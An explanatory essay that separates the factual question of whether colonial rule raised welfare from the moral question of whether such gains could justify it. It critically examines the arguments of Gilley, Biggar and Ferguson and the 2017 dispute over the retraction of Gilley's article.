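# Did Colonial Rule Improve Welfare, and Would That Justify It?

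## Two separate questions about colonial rule

Colonial rule is the government of a territory by a distant state that the inhabitants did not choose and cannot remove. By the early twentieth century, European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and most of those territories became independent in the three decades after the Second World War. Historians, economists and philosophers still disagree about how colonial rule affected the people who lived under it and how to judge it.

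That dispute mixes two questions. The factual question is whether colonial rule left people better off than they would otherwise have been. The moral question is whether such a gain would have been enough to justify outsiders ruling them. A defence of colonial rule on grounds of welfare needs a yes to both, and a critic can deny either one while accepting the other. Evidence about wages or mortality bears only on the factual question.

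Whether colonial rule improved welfare and whether that would justify it are easy to treat as one question. The political scientist Bruce Gilley (2017), in *The Case for Colonialism*, quotes with approval a test from the historian of empire David Abernethy. Abernethy thinks the case for colonial rule is strong where its effect was positive on balance, compared with what would probably have happened without it, and calls colonialism "morally indefensible" where the effect was negative. On this test, the moral verdict follows from the net effect. The economic historians Dupraz and Rueda, in *There Is No “Case for Colonialism”*, object that colonialism was never a development policy to be judged by weighing harms and benefits. Abernethy's list of effects also puts "human dignity" and training for self-government alongside material well-being, so what looks like measurement already includes a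 good part of the moral question.

### Welfare, counterfactuals, self-determination and domination

Welfare means how well people's lives go. Researchers on colonial rule measure it by income, wages, height, health, schooling and lifespan. One can improve while another worsens, so any overall verdict depends on how much weight each gets. Gilley admits this difficulty and says, for example, that in a harshly patriarchal society women's access to justice may have mattered more than the protection of indigenous land rights, though someone else could weigh them the other way.

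Any judgement about welfare also depends on whose lives are counted. In 1925 a French colonial magazine praised France's "civilising work" in the Congo with a picture of the Congo-Océan railway. Dupraz and Rueda reprint the picture with the estimate that 20,000 forced labourers died building the line. A survey of incomes along the track decades later would reflect the railway's effect on trade but not those deaths.

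A counterfactual is what would have happened without the event or policy being studied. Suppose life expectancy in a colony rose from 30 to 40 years under foreign rule (the numbers are invented). If it would have reached 35 without that rule, the rule added five years. If it would have reached 43, because vaccines and steamships were spreading anyway, the rule lowered life expectancy by three years. The rise from 30 to 40 is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to establish whether the rule helped. Researchers can only estimate the counterfactual. According to Gilley, a good estimate has to cover worldwide economic and technological trends, the likely course of indigenous development, regional factors, and the contact with the West that would have come without colonial government.

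Self-determination is a people's claim to decide its own political status and run its own common affairs. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed this claim for colonised peoples in Resolution 1514 of 1960. In *Justice and Colonialism*, the political philosopher Margaret Moore (2016) uses a thought experiment to separate self-determination from welfare. She imagines a colony that an imperial authority rules unfairly and exploitatively, and that local elites rule just as unfairly after independence. Anyone who thinks that something important has changed is giving weight to something besides how well people live.

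To be dominated is to be subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they use that power kindly. A governor who builds clinics dominates the people they treat if he could close the clinics tomorrow and no one in the colony could stop him. This remains true even if the people's health improves every year.

### Four combinations of answers

Gilley answers yes to both questions, though he justifies colonial rule by its subjects' acceptance of it as well as by its benefits. In *On Relational Injustice*, the philosopher Brian Wong argues that historical colonialism was wrong even if it did more good than harm, without claiming that it did.

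Dadabhai Naoroji, who presided over the Indian National Congress in 1906, denied both that British rule had improved Indian welfare and that such an improvement would justify it. *India. National Congress*, a press cable from that December, reports his argument that even good government could not replace self-government, so an "economically evil" one certainly could not.

The remaining view is that foreign rule could in principle be rightful but that colonial rule did not improve welfare. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor comes closest to it. Cato Unbound's *Colonialism by Any Other Name?* (2017) summarises Taylor as holding that foreign rule can sometimes be legitimate but in practice almost never is. Taylor also blames colonial subjection for the poor performance of many African states since independence, in a passage that Gilley quotes and disputes in *The Case for Colonialism: A Response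 to My Critics* (2021). Taylor's position matches this view only loosely, because someone can accept foreign rule in principle on grounds other than a gain in welfare.

| | A gain would entitle outsiders to rule | A gain would not entitle outsiders to rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Colonial rule raised welfare** | Gilley | Wong, for argument's sake |
| **Colonial rule did not raise welfare** | Taylor, roughly | Naoroji |

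The rows are cruder than the columns because Abernethy's test applies to particular "times and places", so a person could consistently put one colony in the top row and its neighbour in the bottom one.

### Forms of colonial rule

"Colonialism" covers several arrangements, and Moore doubts that they share a single core. In settler colonies, such as those in the Americas from the sixteenth century and in Australia and New Zealand in the nineteenth, people from the ruling country moved permanently and as a group, aiming to reproduce their own society overseas. This produced three parties with different interests: the imperial government, the settlers, and the people who already lived there. Settlement also involved taking land on a scale that Moore thinks general theories of colonial injustice overlook. Settler colonies complicate the factual question too, because average income in Australia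 today mostly reflects the incomes of people descended from settlers and later immigrants, and is a poor measure of what colonisation did to Aboriginal Australians.

Under company rule, a chartered trading firm governed the territory. The British East India Company began with a trading monopoly and came to exercise jurisdiction over most of the Indian subcontinent. A 1773 Act of Parliament made clear that it held this power on behalf of the Crown. Under direct rule, the imperial state administered the territory itself, as Britain did in much of India after the rebellions of 1857. Under indirect rule, local assemblies or indigenous rulers might do the daily work of government while the imperial power kept sovereignty, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes the British practice. One empire could use all of these at once, and British India combined directly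 governed provinces with hundreds of princely states.

### Which colonies, and which years

Gilley counts only British, French, German, Belgian, Dutch and Portuguese colonies from the early nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. Following Abernethy, Gilley justifies the start date by arguing that formal political control became the dominant mode of European empire only in this later period, and that the industrial revolution had by then changed what empires could do. Abernethy dates the period from the Anglo-Burmese war of 1824. The historian Berny Sèbe, in Cato Unbound's *The Case against Historical Anachronism* (2017), also treats the later period separately, when a "civilizing mission" had replaced forced religious conversion as the official creed. Sèbe adds that the later creed had prominent opponents, including the French politician Georges Clemenceau in the 1880s.

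The choice of dates removes some harms from the case against colonialism, but it also affects which countries are used for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that the indigenous population of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola fell from 250,000 to 15,000 in two decades of Spanish rule. Haiti, which occupies the western part of that island, later became a French slave colony. Because Haiti left French rule before or around the start of the chosen period, Gilley lists it among the countries without "a significant colonial history", which he uses to show how places fare without colonialism. Haiti is a strange choice for this control group, because any lasting damage from conquest and slavery there would make later colonies look better by comparison.

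The argument over territory centres on the Congo. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 until the Belgian state took over in 1908, and according to The New York Review of Books he called himself its "proprietor". Forced labour for rubber made the regime notorious. Gilley excludes the Leopold years because, he argues, a colony properly so called answered to the institutions of a liberal state at home. Adam Hochschild, whose book *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) brought the Free State's atrocities to a wide readership, rejects this. In *The Ghost Still Haunts*, an exchange with Gilley, he compared Leopold's regime to the British and Dutch East India companies, which also conscripted labour and deployed soldiers, and noted that many of Leopold's officials kept the same or similar posts after 1908.

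Gilley draws a real distinction here but does not apply it consistently. The British company answered to Parliament, at least on paper, while Leopold's Congo answered to no one in Belgium but Leopold. Yet as evidence that subjects welcomed colonial rule, Gilley cites Sarawak in Borneo, where the Sultan of Brunei made the English traveller James Brooke rajah in 1841 and Brooke's family ruled until 1946. Britain did not make Sarawak a protectorate until 1888, so for its first 47 years it was the domain of Brooke or his family, much as the Congo was Leopold's.

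Whether the Free State counts as colonial affects how Belgian rule is judged. Gilley calls it "precisely the counterfactual to colonial rule", which excludes its forced labour from the harms of colonialism and makes it the comparison by which Belgian rule looks good. This classification also sets the baseline at 1908. Hochschild cites a colonial commission's estimate that the Congo's population halved between 1880 and 1920. Gilley replies that it stayed at roughly 8 to 10 million from 1885 to 1908, and blames disease for most of the decline that did occur. If anything like Hochschild's figure is right, Congolese society was already devastated by 1908, and some of the later improvement was recovery.

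### Improving despotism, trusteeship and the reply

The classic liberal defence of colonial rule is in chapter 18 of John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill divided Britain's dependencies into those "ripe" for representative government, such as Canada and Australia, and those he thought were not, such as India. He wanted the fullest internal self-government for the first group but defended despotism for the second. Some peoples, he argued, need a firm ruler to teach them what they lack, and others will advance only if they happen to get a good despot. In his view, native dynasties produce good despots rarely and by accident, while a more advanced nation ought to be able to supply them constantly. He concluded that foreign rule over such peoples is as legitimate as any other if it is the kind that "most facilitates their transition to a higher stage of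 improvement". He called rulers who do not even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

The condition requires colonial rule to prepare people for a "higher civilisation" better than any other available government would, so a rise in incomes would not be enough to meet it. The argument's ranking of peoples came from a theory, common among Scottish and English writers of the time, that all societies pass through the same stages from savagery to commerce. Without that theory, the argument has no group of peoples to apply to.

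Mill then spent most of the chapter explaining why foreigners govern badly. They do not know the country and cannot tell which informants to trust. Settlers treat the inhabitants as "mere dirt under their feet", and the public at home listens to the settlers rather than the inhabitants. Mill wrote that, strictly speaking, "government of one people by another does not and cannot exist"; one people can only keep another as "a human cattle farm" or appoint some good men to look after it. His remedy was a permanent body of trained administrators, shielded from party politics and modeled on the East India Company, which Parliament had recently stripped of its powers. He credited the system with "constant, if not very rapid, improvement" in India's prosperity, but he was not a neutral witness, having worked for the Company for most of his life. A more serious problem is that he also called responsibility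 to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government", and even well-trained administrators could not supply it.

Mill described rule over a dependency as a "moral trust". Under this idea, later called trusteeship, outsiders govern for the benefit of the ruled, usually until the outsiders judge them ready to govern themselves. Edmund Burke had already attacked the East India Company in 1783 for betraying such a trust. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations applied the phrase "sacred trust of civilisation" to former German and Ottoman territories, and the United Nations set up a trusteeship system in 1945. A beneficiary in private law can take a trustee to court, but colonial subjects could mostly appeal only to the colonial power, which also decided when they were ready for self-government.

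Some liberals defended empire without claiming that it benefited the people it ruled. Alexis de Tocqueville backed the conquest of Algeria for the sake of France's standing, while conceding that "we are now fighting far more barbarously than the Arabs themselves". The table above does not cover this defence because it does not appeal to the welfare of the governed.

The best-known reply to trusteeship is that good government is no substitute for self-government. Barry Popik, in *Good government is no substitute for self-government*, records a version circulating online under Gandhi's name. A firmer source is a speech on Ireland that Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader, gave at Stirling on 23 November 1905, weeks before he became prime minister. He advised Irish nationalists to accept partial reforms so long as these led towards a representative Irish authority. He said good administration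 was good in itself, but "good government can never be a substitute for government by the ...". J. A. Spender's biography, *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman*, prints the passage. Campbell-Bannerman did not oppose the empire, and in the same speech he hoped to see Ireland a "contented portion of the Empire".

Thirteen months later Naoroji used the sentence as the theme of his presidential address to the Congress in Calcutta. He was 81 and, according to Scroll.in, too frail to read the speech himself. He pointed out that Russian peasants had a parliament and that the Boers had secured self-government, and asked whether Indians were not more entitled to it.

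The Spectator's *Self-Government for India* (1906) answered within days. The editors accepted Campbell-Bannerman's principle for "the Anglo-Saxon race" and most European nations but flatly denied it for Asia, where they thought good government and popular government incompatible. They held that Britain's duty was to think of "the interests of the governed". This was trusteeship without an end date, since a people unfit "by race and religion" will not become ready. They also trusted the British public to keep India's autocracy honest. Mill, writing from inside the system 45 years earlier, had thought this close to the worst safeguard available. The editors were certain that Indians would reject self-government if someone explained it to them and held a vote, but nobody held one. John Morley, the minister now responsible for India, had been among the Liberals keenest to campaign openly for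 Irish Home Rule in 1905, but by the time the article appeared he had told Parliament that he saw no prospect of self-government for India in the foreseeable future.

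## The case that colonial rule was beneficial and accepted

Mill defended despotism only over peoples he thought unready for anything better, and only if it improved them. Bruce Gilley made a broader defence in a 2017 article, which its publisher withdrew within weeks after threats to the editor. He argues that Western rule was, in most colonies, "objectively beneficial and subjectively legitimate". He means that it met needs such as security, health and income better than the likely alternative, and that the people under it treated it as rightful. He infers the legitimacy from their conduct, such as enlisting in colonial armies and sending their children to colonial schools.

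The claim about legitimacy also supports the claim about benefits. No single weighting of gains and losses fits every colony, so Gilley suggests deferring to the people affected. If millions moved closer to colonial government, they had in effect judged that the gains outweighed the losses. This inference holds only if they had tolerable alternatives, and Gilley calls their choices "relatively voluntary".

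### The gains and the evidence for them

The gains Gilley lists include the abolition of slavery, better public health, more schooling, basic infrastructure, improved administration, wider employment, rights for women and the enfranchisement of excluded groups such as India's untouchables. The original article gave the subject 126 words and a handful of references. In his reply to critics, Gilley admits those references were "clearly insufficient" and points to a bibliography of more than 500 books and articles that he has since compiled.

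The bibliography answers critics who said he had no evidence, but it can't show where the balance of evidence lies, because he compiled it to support his claim. He admits that it isn't a balanced survey and says that one would only add to the "it's complicated" school of thought. He also grants that an essay by the economists Leander Heldring and James Robinson, who conclude that colonialism harmed African development overall, meets the highest standards of scientific inquiry.

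Some of Gilley's new evidence supports only a narrower claim. He cites a study by Gabriele Cappelli and Joerg Baten, who found that British rule raised education in Africa while the other empires, taken together, made no significant difference. Gilley replies that British colonies account for three quarters of all the years that countries spent under colonial rule. That may support a claim about the average colony, but it doesn't show that French, Belgian or Portuguese rule was beneficial.

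Gilley regards the end of slave-trading as the gain that critics find hardest to dismiss. The historian Martin Klein, a critic, agrees that colonial rule ended the trade and much of slavery with it. But Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, before the period Gilley defends, so he can't count that ban as a benefit of later colonial rule while leaving out the century and a half of British slave-trading before it. He can fairly credit later colonial governments with suppressing slave raids in the territories they took over.

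Many of those governments also forced their subjects to work. Gilley defends this as a substitute for taxes where collecting them was impractical, and calls it the "most fair and liberal" way to provide public services. This forced labour was usually less terrible than slavery, but anyone who counts abolition as a gain in freedom has to count forced labour as a loss of freedom. Abernethy's test for judging colonial rule includes people's choices about their own labour among its criteria.

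### Compared with what?

Gilley's strongest argument is about what critics compare colonial rule with. Klein had pointed out that life expectancy in most African countries was around 40 at independence and is now over 60. Gilley answers that it would have risen anyway, so critics should compare a country's rate of improvement with the regional or global trend, before and after the change of government. He also objects that a much-cited study by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compares colonies with other colonies. Such a study can show which kinds of colonial rule did better, but not whether a country gained from being a colony.

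His comparisons are looser. If colonial rule caused poverty, he argues, Ethiopia ought to be the economic miracle of Africa, since Europeans barely colonised it. Ethiopia's poverty shows only that escaping colonial rule is not enough to make a country rich. Thailand, which is on the same list of uncolonised countries, is now richer than the former colonies of Burma, Cambodia and Laos but poorer than Malaysia, also a former colony. Countries that escaped conquest also tended to be unusual in ways that could have affected their later incomes anyway, such as having a strong state or difficult terrain.

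Gilley also accuses critics of faulting colonial rulers both for disrupting too much and for disrupting too little. In his account, critics complain that new borders forced different groups together, but also that keeping old ones entrenched tribalism. Marxist historians condemned colonial governments for neglecting public health, and also for providing it in order to exploit healthier workers. If critics count every policy as a harm, no evidence could count in colonialism's favour.

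The warning is fair, but the complaints often concern different things. A government can wreck a working system of courts and then build too few of its own. Some of the supposed contradictions are only disagreements between scholars. Jeffrey Herbst thought colonial governments did too little state-building in Africa, while Crawford Young thought they did too much. When James Stacey Taylor objected that the two complaints about public health are compatible, Gilley conceded that they involve "no necessary contradiction". He still sees a practical one, because clinics require people's taxes or work.

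### Guinea-Bissau

Gilley blames much of the suffering in former colonies on the movements that ended colonial rule, and Guinea-Bissau in West Africa is his main example. Portugal brought the territory under control in 1936 and, by his account, quadrupled its rice output. In 1963 Amílcar Cabral's guerrillas went to war against Portuguese rule with foreign training and arms. Gilley writes that the war killed 15,000 people "and at least as many civilians" in a population of 600,000, and displaced another 150,000. Independence came in 1974, and conflict killed at least 10,000 more. He then compares the colony with the independent state:

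| | Portuguese rule | After independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Rice output** | 182,000 tons at its peak | 80,000 tons in 1980 |
| **Yearly gain in life expectancy** | 0.73 years in the late colonial period | 0.3 years up to 2015 |

Guinea-Bissau clearly did badly after 1974. To show that the end of Portuguese rule was the reason, Gilley would have to separate its effect from that of the war. A war that drove a quarter of the population from their homes would have cut the rice harvest whoever won it. He holds Cabral responsible for the war, but Portugal also chose to fight for eleven years. A 1971 article in *The Times* that Gilley cites on Cabral's foreign support is headlined "West African Leader Seeks Talks with Portugal".

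Gilley also compares rice output in the best year under Portuguese rule with output in a single year soon after the war. He doesn't date the peak, so part of the fall may have happened before Portugal left. He mocks scholars who blamed the weather but gives no rainfall figures. Averages over several years on each side would be a fairer test. His better evidence is that rice output per person is still only a third of its level under Portuguese rule, since one bad harvest can't explain a gap that has lasted for decades. Even that is an imperfect measure of how well people eat, because many farmers have switched to cashews and buy imported rice with the proceeds.

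By the standard he applied to Klein, Gilley should have compared Guinea-Bissau's life expectancy with that of its neighbours before and after independence. He puts it at 55 in 2015, so a gain of 0.3 years annually since 1974 implies that it was about 43 at independence. If it had kept rising by 0.73 years annually, it would have reached about 73 by 2015, slightly above the world average. A very poor West African country would be unlikely to achieve that under any government. New drugs and vaccines had helped to produce fast gains in much of the poor world after 1945, and HIV slowed or reversed progress in much of sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s.

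Even if Gilley filled all these gaps, the comparison would show only that Portugal's departure in 1974, after that war, left people worse off than continued Portuguese rule would have. It would not show that they had gained from Portugal's arrival, and his case for colonial rule depends on both claims.

In his reply, Gilley defends Guinea-Bissau as a deliberately hard case, because Portugal was poor and authoritarian and he could have picked Botswana or the Bahamas. He adds that the colony spent 25 per cent of its 1952 and 1953 budgets on health and 27 per cent on infrastructure, though Portugal's first development plan dates only from 1953, ten years before the war. But Guinea-Bissau is also an easy case in one respect, because few countries have fared worse since independence. Gilley says that at least half of the 80 countries that became independent after the Second World War went through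 "similar trauma", but he gives no count.

His account of these failures also weakens his case under Abernethy's test, which puts "training for self-government" first. Gilley thinks most new states lacked the capacity to govern themselves. He cites an estimate that Bangladesh, at its current pace, needs another 244 years to build a highly capable state. Britain had ruled Bengal for nearly two centuries, so its record of training people there for self-government looks poor. Gilley answers that nationalists and Cold War pressures cut the preparation short. In 1955 Julius Nyerere, the future leader of Tanganyika, thought his country needed another twenty years, but it became independent in six. That is a reasonable defence for Tanganyika, which Britain had held only since the First World War, but a much weaker one for Bengal.

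### Biggar's moral defence

The Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar defends only the British Empire, and does so more cautiously than Gilley. In *The Times* in 2017, he praised Gilley's article, and the outcry that followed led a publisher to invite him to write a book, according to ConservativeHome. *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023) addresses eight questions, including whether greed drove the empire, whether it was essentially racist, whether it involved genocide and whether undemocratic rule was necessarily illegitimate.

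Biggar concludes that the empire contained evils, some of them very grave, but was "not essentially racist, exploitative or wantonly violent". He thinks that from the early nineteenth century, Christian humanitarianism and a commitment to public service increasingly tempered the empire's pursuit of trade and strategic advantage.

In *Can we give colonialism a moral reckoning?*, a sympathetic review, John Root says Biggar's book examines what people at the time intended and what choices they had, rather than weighing colonialism's overall benefits against its harms. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, for example, it paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Biggar defends this as a lesser evil than leaving people in slavery until Parliament would accept abolition without compensation. He makes a similar argument about annexation,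 quoting the historian Ronald Hyam's view that the alternative was often rule by European adventurers under no control.

Like Gilley's treatment of Leopold's Congo, that last argument shows only that formal empire may have been better than lawless Europeans. The people of the territory might still have been better off without either, and an imperial government bears some responsibility for what its own subjects do abroad.

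Biggar draws on the sociologist Michael Hechter in discussing whether undemocratic rule was illegitimate. Hechter wrote that "good alien government may be better than bad native government", and Quillette's *Colonialism and Its Discontents* treats this as the view that Biggar's book elaborates. According to the New Statesman, Biggar also quotes with approval Mill's defence of despotism over "barbarians" for their own improvement. If Hechter is right, foreign rule is not always illegitimate, but this does not show that British rule was legitimate in any particular colony.

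Critics think Biggar's method biases his conclusions. The writer Kenan Malik (2023), in *rewriting colonialism*, objects that Biggar looks for a good motive behind every colonial act, and for exonerating circumstances when he can't find one. Malik's example is racial segregation, which Biggar attributes to a wish to protect native peoples from settlers. The historian Alan Lester, in the University of Sussex's *On Colonialism* (2023), adds that Biggar's factual errors all tend to excuse the empire. Judging an empire by its intentions does risk this kind of bias, because officials wrote most of the surviving accounts of their own intentions.

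Biggar's verdict also depends heavily on the word "essentially". Root thinks Biggar overstates it, since Caribbean slavery was "brazen exploitation" and the reprisals after the Indian rebellion of 1857 were often deliberately cruel. Biggar could accept both facts and keep his conclusion, as long as cruelty and exploitation were not part of the empire's essential character. This makes his verdict hard to refute, but it also does less to defend the empire than it might seem to. He denies that the empire was essentially cruel or exploitative, which leaves open whether the people it ruled gained from it.

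### Ferguson on Indian incomes

The historian Niall Ferguson makes a more economic argument in *Empire* (2003), in pages that L'origine de Bert's *On the Myth of the Overwhelming Iniquity of the British Empire* (2024) reprints. He credits the empire with spreading trade, investment and the rule of law. But he concedes that between 1757 and 1947 income per head rose by 347 per cent in Britain and only 14 per cent in India.

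Ferguson argues that income in India shifted towards the poor, which the average does not show. The British overthrew India's ruling elites and took over their share of national income, which he puts at about 5 per cent. The village economy, which included about three quarters of Indians, increased its share of after-tax income from 45 to 54 per cent. He concludes that there is "little doubt" that British rule reduced inequality. On this view, the old elites lost a great deal, but most villagers exchanged one set of distant rulers for another without paying more.

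Ferguson's figures imply that average village income rose by about 37 per cent (1.14 × 54 ÷ 45), if villagers stayed the same share of the population. Over 190 years that is less than 0.2 per cent a year. The village economy included landlords and moneylenders as well as labourers, so the poor may not have benefited from its larger share. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy, in *Inequality in Colonial India*, warns that missing data on peasant incomes make it hard to generalise about inequality at all. His warning makes Ferguson's "little doubt" look too confident, and Roy is not a hostile critic, since both Gilley and Biggar rely on his work.

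Indian nationalists had long complained that Britain drained India's wealth. Ferguson puts this drain at little more than 1 per cent of India's output a year between 1868 and 1930, against 7 to 10 per cent for the Dutch in Indonesia. He weighs it against £400 million of British investment by 1914, an eightfold increase in irrigated land and an 11-year rise in life expectancy. Even a drain of 1 per cent could matter, because Indian income per head was growing by less than 0.1 per cent a year on average. Indians might not have invested the money if they had kept it, but if they had done so at a return of, say, 10 per cent, growth would have been roughly 0.1 percentage points higher, more than double the actual rate.

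Ferguson then asks whether Indians would have been better off under the Mughals, the Dutch or the Russians, and notes that China did not prosper under Chinese rulers. *India and the great divergence* partly supports him. It estimates that Indian income per head fell steadily through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and stabilised in the nineteenth, so the decline began well before British rule. But its estimates also suggest that India was fairly prosperous at the height of the Mughal Empire, and that its industrial output fell in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, as British power was spreading.

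The comparison with China is weaker. Times Higher Education's *Scarred subjects testify to failure of imperial bearers*, a review of the book, replies that China had an overcrowded countryside and a deliberately isolationist dynasty, problems that India did not have before British rule. UCLA's *Empires Good And Evil* adds that each writer on the subject compares British rule with a different alternative. It argues that India would probably not have split into many small states without the British, because the Mughals had left a strong legacy of cohesion. Someone who shares that view will judge British rule more harshly than someone who thinks the alternative was a century of war between successor states, even if they agree on all the figures for the period of British rule.

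### Intentions, violence and what should follow

Gilley's case depends on colonial rule having been beneficial and accepted, and it could succeed even if the colonisers were selfish. When critics complain that colonial powers wanted raw materials and cheap labour, he replies that he "cannot think of a more noble aim", since developing those resources was how poor economies would modernise. Biggar puts far more weight on officials' intentions. Ferguson says the British Empire was never altruistic, but argues that it kept producing liberal critics in Britain who judged it by the ideal of liberty its defenders professed. In his account, it became hard to refuse colonised peoples that liberty once they had adopted British institutions, so the empire tended to bring about its own end.

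The three differ most sharply on violence. Gilley believes that most colonial violence was justified, and that the rest was never bad enough to make colonial rule illegitimate. He wants critics of Britain's campaign against the Mau Mau rebels in 1950s Kenya to show that its brutality was not a proportionate response to the threat. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since a government that detains and kills people normally has to justify doing so. He also calls Germany's campaign against the Herero of South West Africa "unintentionally brutal", which is very hard to reconcile with General Lothar von Trotha's written order of October 1904 to shoot any Herero found within the colony's borders. The German government acknowledged the killings as genocide in 2021.

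In his longest chapter, Biggar examines six episodes separately, including the First Opium War, the 1857 rebellion and the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed at least 379 unarmed people. He accepts Winston Churchill's description of the massacre as "monstrous". He also points out that at least 493 Sikhs died when the Indian government besieged the Golden Temple in the same city in 1984, which shows that independent governments kill their citizens too. Ferguson is blunter than the other two about the British record. He calls Britain's response to revolts in India, Jamaica and South Africa brutal, and its response to famine in Ireland and India negligent and partly culpable.

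They also disagree about what should be done now. Gilley wants poor countries to revive colonial methods of government and consent to some renewed Western rule. Biggar wants a fairer account of the empire rather than the return of colonies, because he thinks the self-confidence of the British, the unity of the United Kingdom and the security of the West depend on it.

*I'm OK, You're OK On Niall Ferguson's Empire* summarises Ferguson's view that the attempt to run the world without an empire since 1945 has failed and that a global order needs something like one. He has urged the United States to learn from Britain's example. The economist Amartya Sen, in The New Republic's *Disputations*, finds this puzzling because Ferguson himself regards British rule as benign only from the mid-nineteenth century, after a hundred years of what Sen calls "doubtful practice". On that timeline, an American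 empire that closely followed the British example would also need a century to become benign.

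## The public disputes over pro-empire scholarship

Gilley's call for new colonies and Biggar's more cautious defence of the British record both provoked public campaigns. Some critics disputed their evidence. Others argued about whether a journal should have published Gilley or whether Oxford should have hosted Biggar's research, questions that do not depend on whether colonial rule raised welfare.

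### How a journal published and withdrew Gilley's article

By Gilley's account, he first sent the article to the *Journal of Intervention and Statebuilding*, where it got one favourable and one unfavourable review. The editor asked his board whether to publish it, and they told him it was too politically controversial. Gilley then offered it to *Third World Quarterly*, a development journal with an anti-colonial tradition, for a special issue on "the new imperialism". The guest editors declined to send it out for review.

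The journal's editor, Shahid Qadir, then sent Gilley's article to two referees as an ordinary submission. One recommended minor revisions and the other rejection, according to the publisher's timeline in Retraction Watch's *"Credible threats of personal violence" against editor prompt withdrawal of colonialism paper* (2017). Gilley made major revisions, and Qadir decided to publish. The article appeared online on 8 September 2017 as a "viewpoint", the journal's category for opinion essays.

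Two petitions soon demanded its retraction and collected more than 15,000 signatures between them. On 19 September, 15 of the journal's 34 board members resigned, and within days Gilley asked to withdraw the article, as Times Higher Education reported. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, at first refused, saying it needed grounds for a retraction. In October it withdrew the article because Qadir had received "serious and credible threats of personal violence". It said it had never before withdrawn an article for that reason.

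Gilley now says he agreed to the withdrawal on 21 September to protect the journal's staff. But a post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, written before the withdrawal, gives his reasons as the "pain" and "anger" the article had caused, and according to the publisher's notice, the threats came after its investigation of the peer review. So the protests alone may have been enough to make him give up the article. In 2018 the National Association of Scholars, on whose board Gilley sits, reprinted it in its journal *Academic Questions*. He says it has had more readers than anything else the journal has run.

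### Was it harmful, badly researched or improperly reviewed?

The protesters made four complaints, often without separating them. In the earlier of the two petitions, *Call for Apology and Retraction from Third World Quarterly*, Wills, Salazar and Leung (2017) put most weight on harm. They called the article an "active attack" on non-white scholars and peoples, and said that such ideas had "real, material consequences" when white supremacist groups were threatening people's safety. They didn't point to anyone the article had endangered. Their argument would also apply to an accurate article, since racists can use true findings too.

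More than 40 academics made a narrower objection in openDemocracy's *Open letter to Third World Quarterly*. They thought a pro-colonial essay did not belong in a journal that awards an Edward Said Prize, named after one of the best-known critics of empire. The letter's introduction acknowledges that arguing with Gilley would treat colonialism's merits as open to debate, while demanding retraction would let him say that his critics had proved his point. The signatories demanded retraction anyway. A journal can reasonably reject an article that doesn't fit its purpose, but poor fit is a weak reason to retract one it has already published.

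The complaint about peer review was partly right. In Jadaliyya's *Letter of Resignation from Members of the Editorial Board* (2017), the departing members wrote that three peer reviewers had rejected the article. They seem to have counted the two guest editors, who had refused to send it for review, and they didn't mention the referee who wanted only minor changes. Editors normally have to decide when referees disagree, so publishing after a split verdict broke no rule. But Qadir had publicly described the process as "rigorous double-blind peer review", and the board never received the reviews it asked for. A week after the resignations, the publisher confirmed that a referee had recommended rejection, and it described no second round of review after Gilley's major revisions.

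The board members also argued that the failed review made the findings unreliable. The Committee on Publication Ethics guidelines list unreliable findings as a ground for retraction, but they require "clear evidence" that misconduct or honest error, such as invented data or a miscalculation, caused the unreliability. A hostile referee's report does not meet that standard.

The other petition focused on the article's scholarship. Farhana Sultana, a geographer who helped organise it, told Inside Higher Ed that the article was inaccurate, selective and uninformed by existing research. The most useful criticism came from people who checked particular citations.

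Gilley cited a review by the essayist Anthony Daniels on Kenya's Mau Mau war to suggest that British rule was better than the likely alternative. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Dillon Tatum pointed out that Daniels wrote in the same review that historians agree "land hunger was at the heart" of the uprising. If colonial land seizures helped cause the war, it might not have happened without colonial rule. Gilley's later defence of his Mau Mau passage is about whether historians measure British violence carefully enough, and does not address the war's causes.

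Taylor, the philosopher who thinks foreign rule can sometimes be legitimate, caught a plainer mistake. Gilley had written that the historian Camille Lefebvre "noted" a contradiction in how scholars of Africa criticise colonial borders, and Taylor replied that she doesn't say this. Gilley conceded that the point was his own, though he still thinks her work supports it.

Gilley found a similar problem in the work of one of his critics. The political scientist Brandon Kendhammer had written that Central Africa lost as much as a third of its population in the early colonial years, citing the historian Jan Vansina. Gilley traced Vansina's source to a Harvard study which, he says, quotes a 1919 estimate that the Congo's population had halved, but rejects it. He calls the population estimates for the Belgian Congo "pure guesswork". If he is right, Hochschild's figure for the Congo's decline is much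 less secure, and so is Gilley's own claim that the population held steady under Leopold, because nobody had better figures for those years.

### Rebut or retract

Taylor (2018), in *The Case Against the Case for Colonialism*, argues that Gilley's article met none of the criteria for retraction and that its opponents should have rebutted it. He then tries to rebut it himself. He calls Gilley's arguments against anti-colonialists "fatally flawed" and finds no justification for the claims that colonial rule was beneficial and that its subjects thought it legitimate.

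The post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives a fuller version of the case against retraction. Anyone who wants a paper retracted for bad arguments must first show that they are bad, which already rebuts the paper. Retracting every paper with bad arguments would also remove a great many others from the record. The post is less fair in suggesting, without evidence, that many signatories had not read the article.

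Sultana answered that only solid work deserves a rebuttal, and that controversy would reward the journal with clicks. That is a decent reason to ignore an article but a poor one for organising a petition against it, since 10,000 signatures also bring attention.

### Biggar's "Ethics and Empire" project

On 30 November 2017, two months after the resignations, Nigel Biggar defended Gilley in *The Times*. At about the same time, Oxford's McDonald Centre, which Biggar directed, announced a research project called "Ethics and Empire". According to Times Higher Education, the project aimed to test defences and criticisms of empire against historical data, and to develop a "Christian ethic of empire". Biggar's *Responding to critics of Ethics and Empire* (2017) records that an undergraduate group protested and that the university replied that it fully supported his freedom to run the project.

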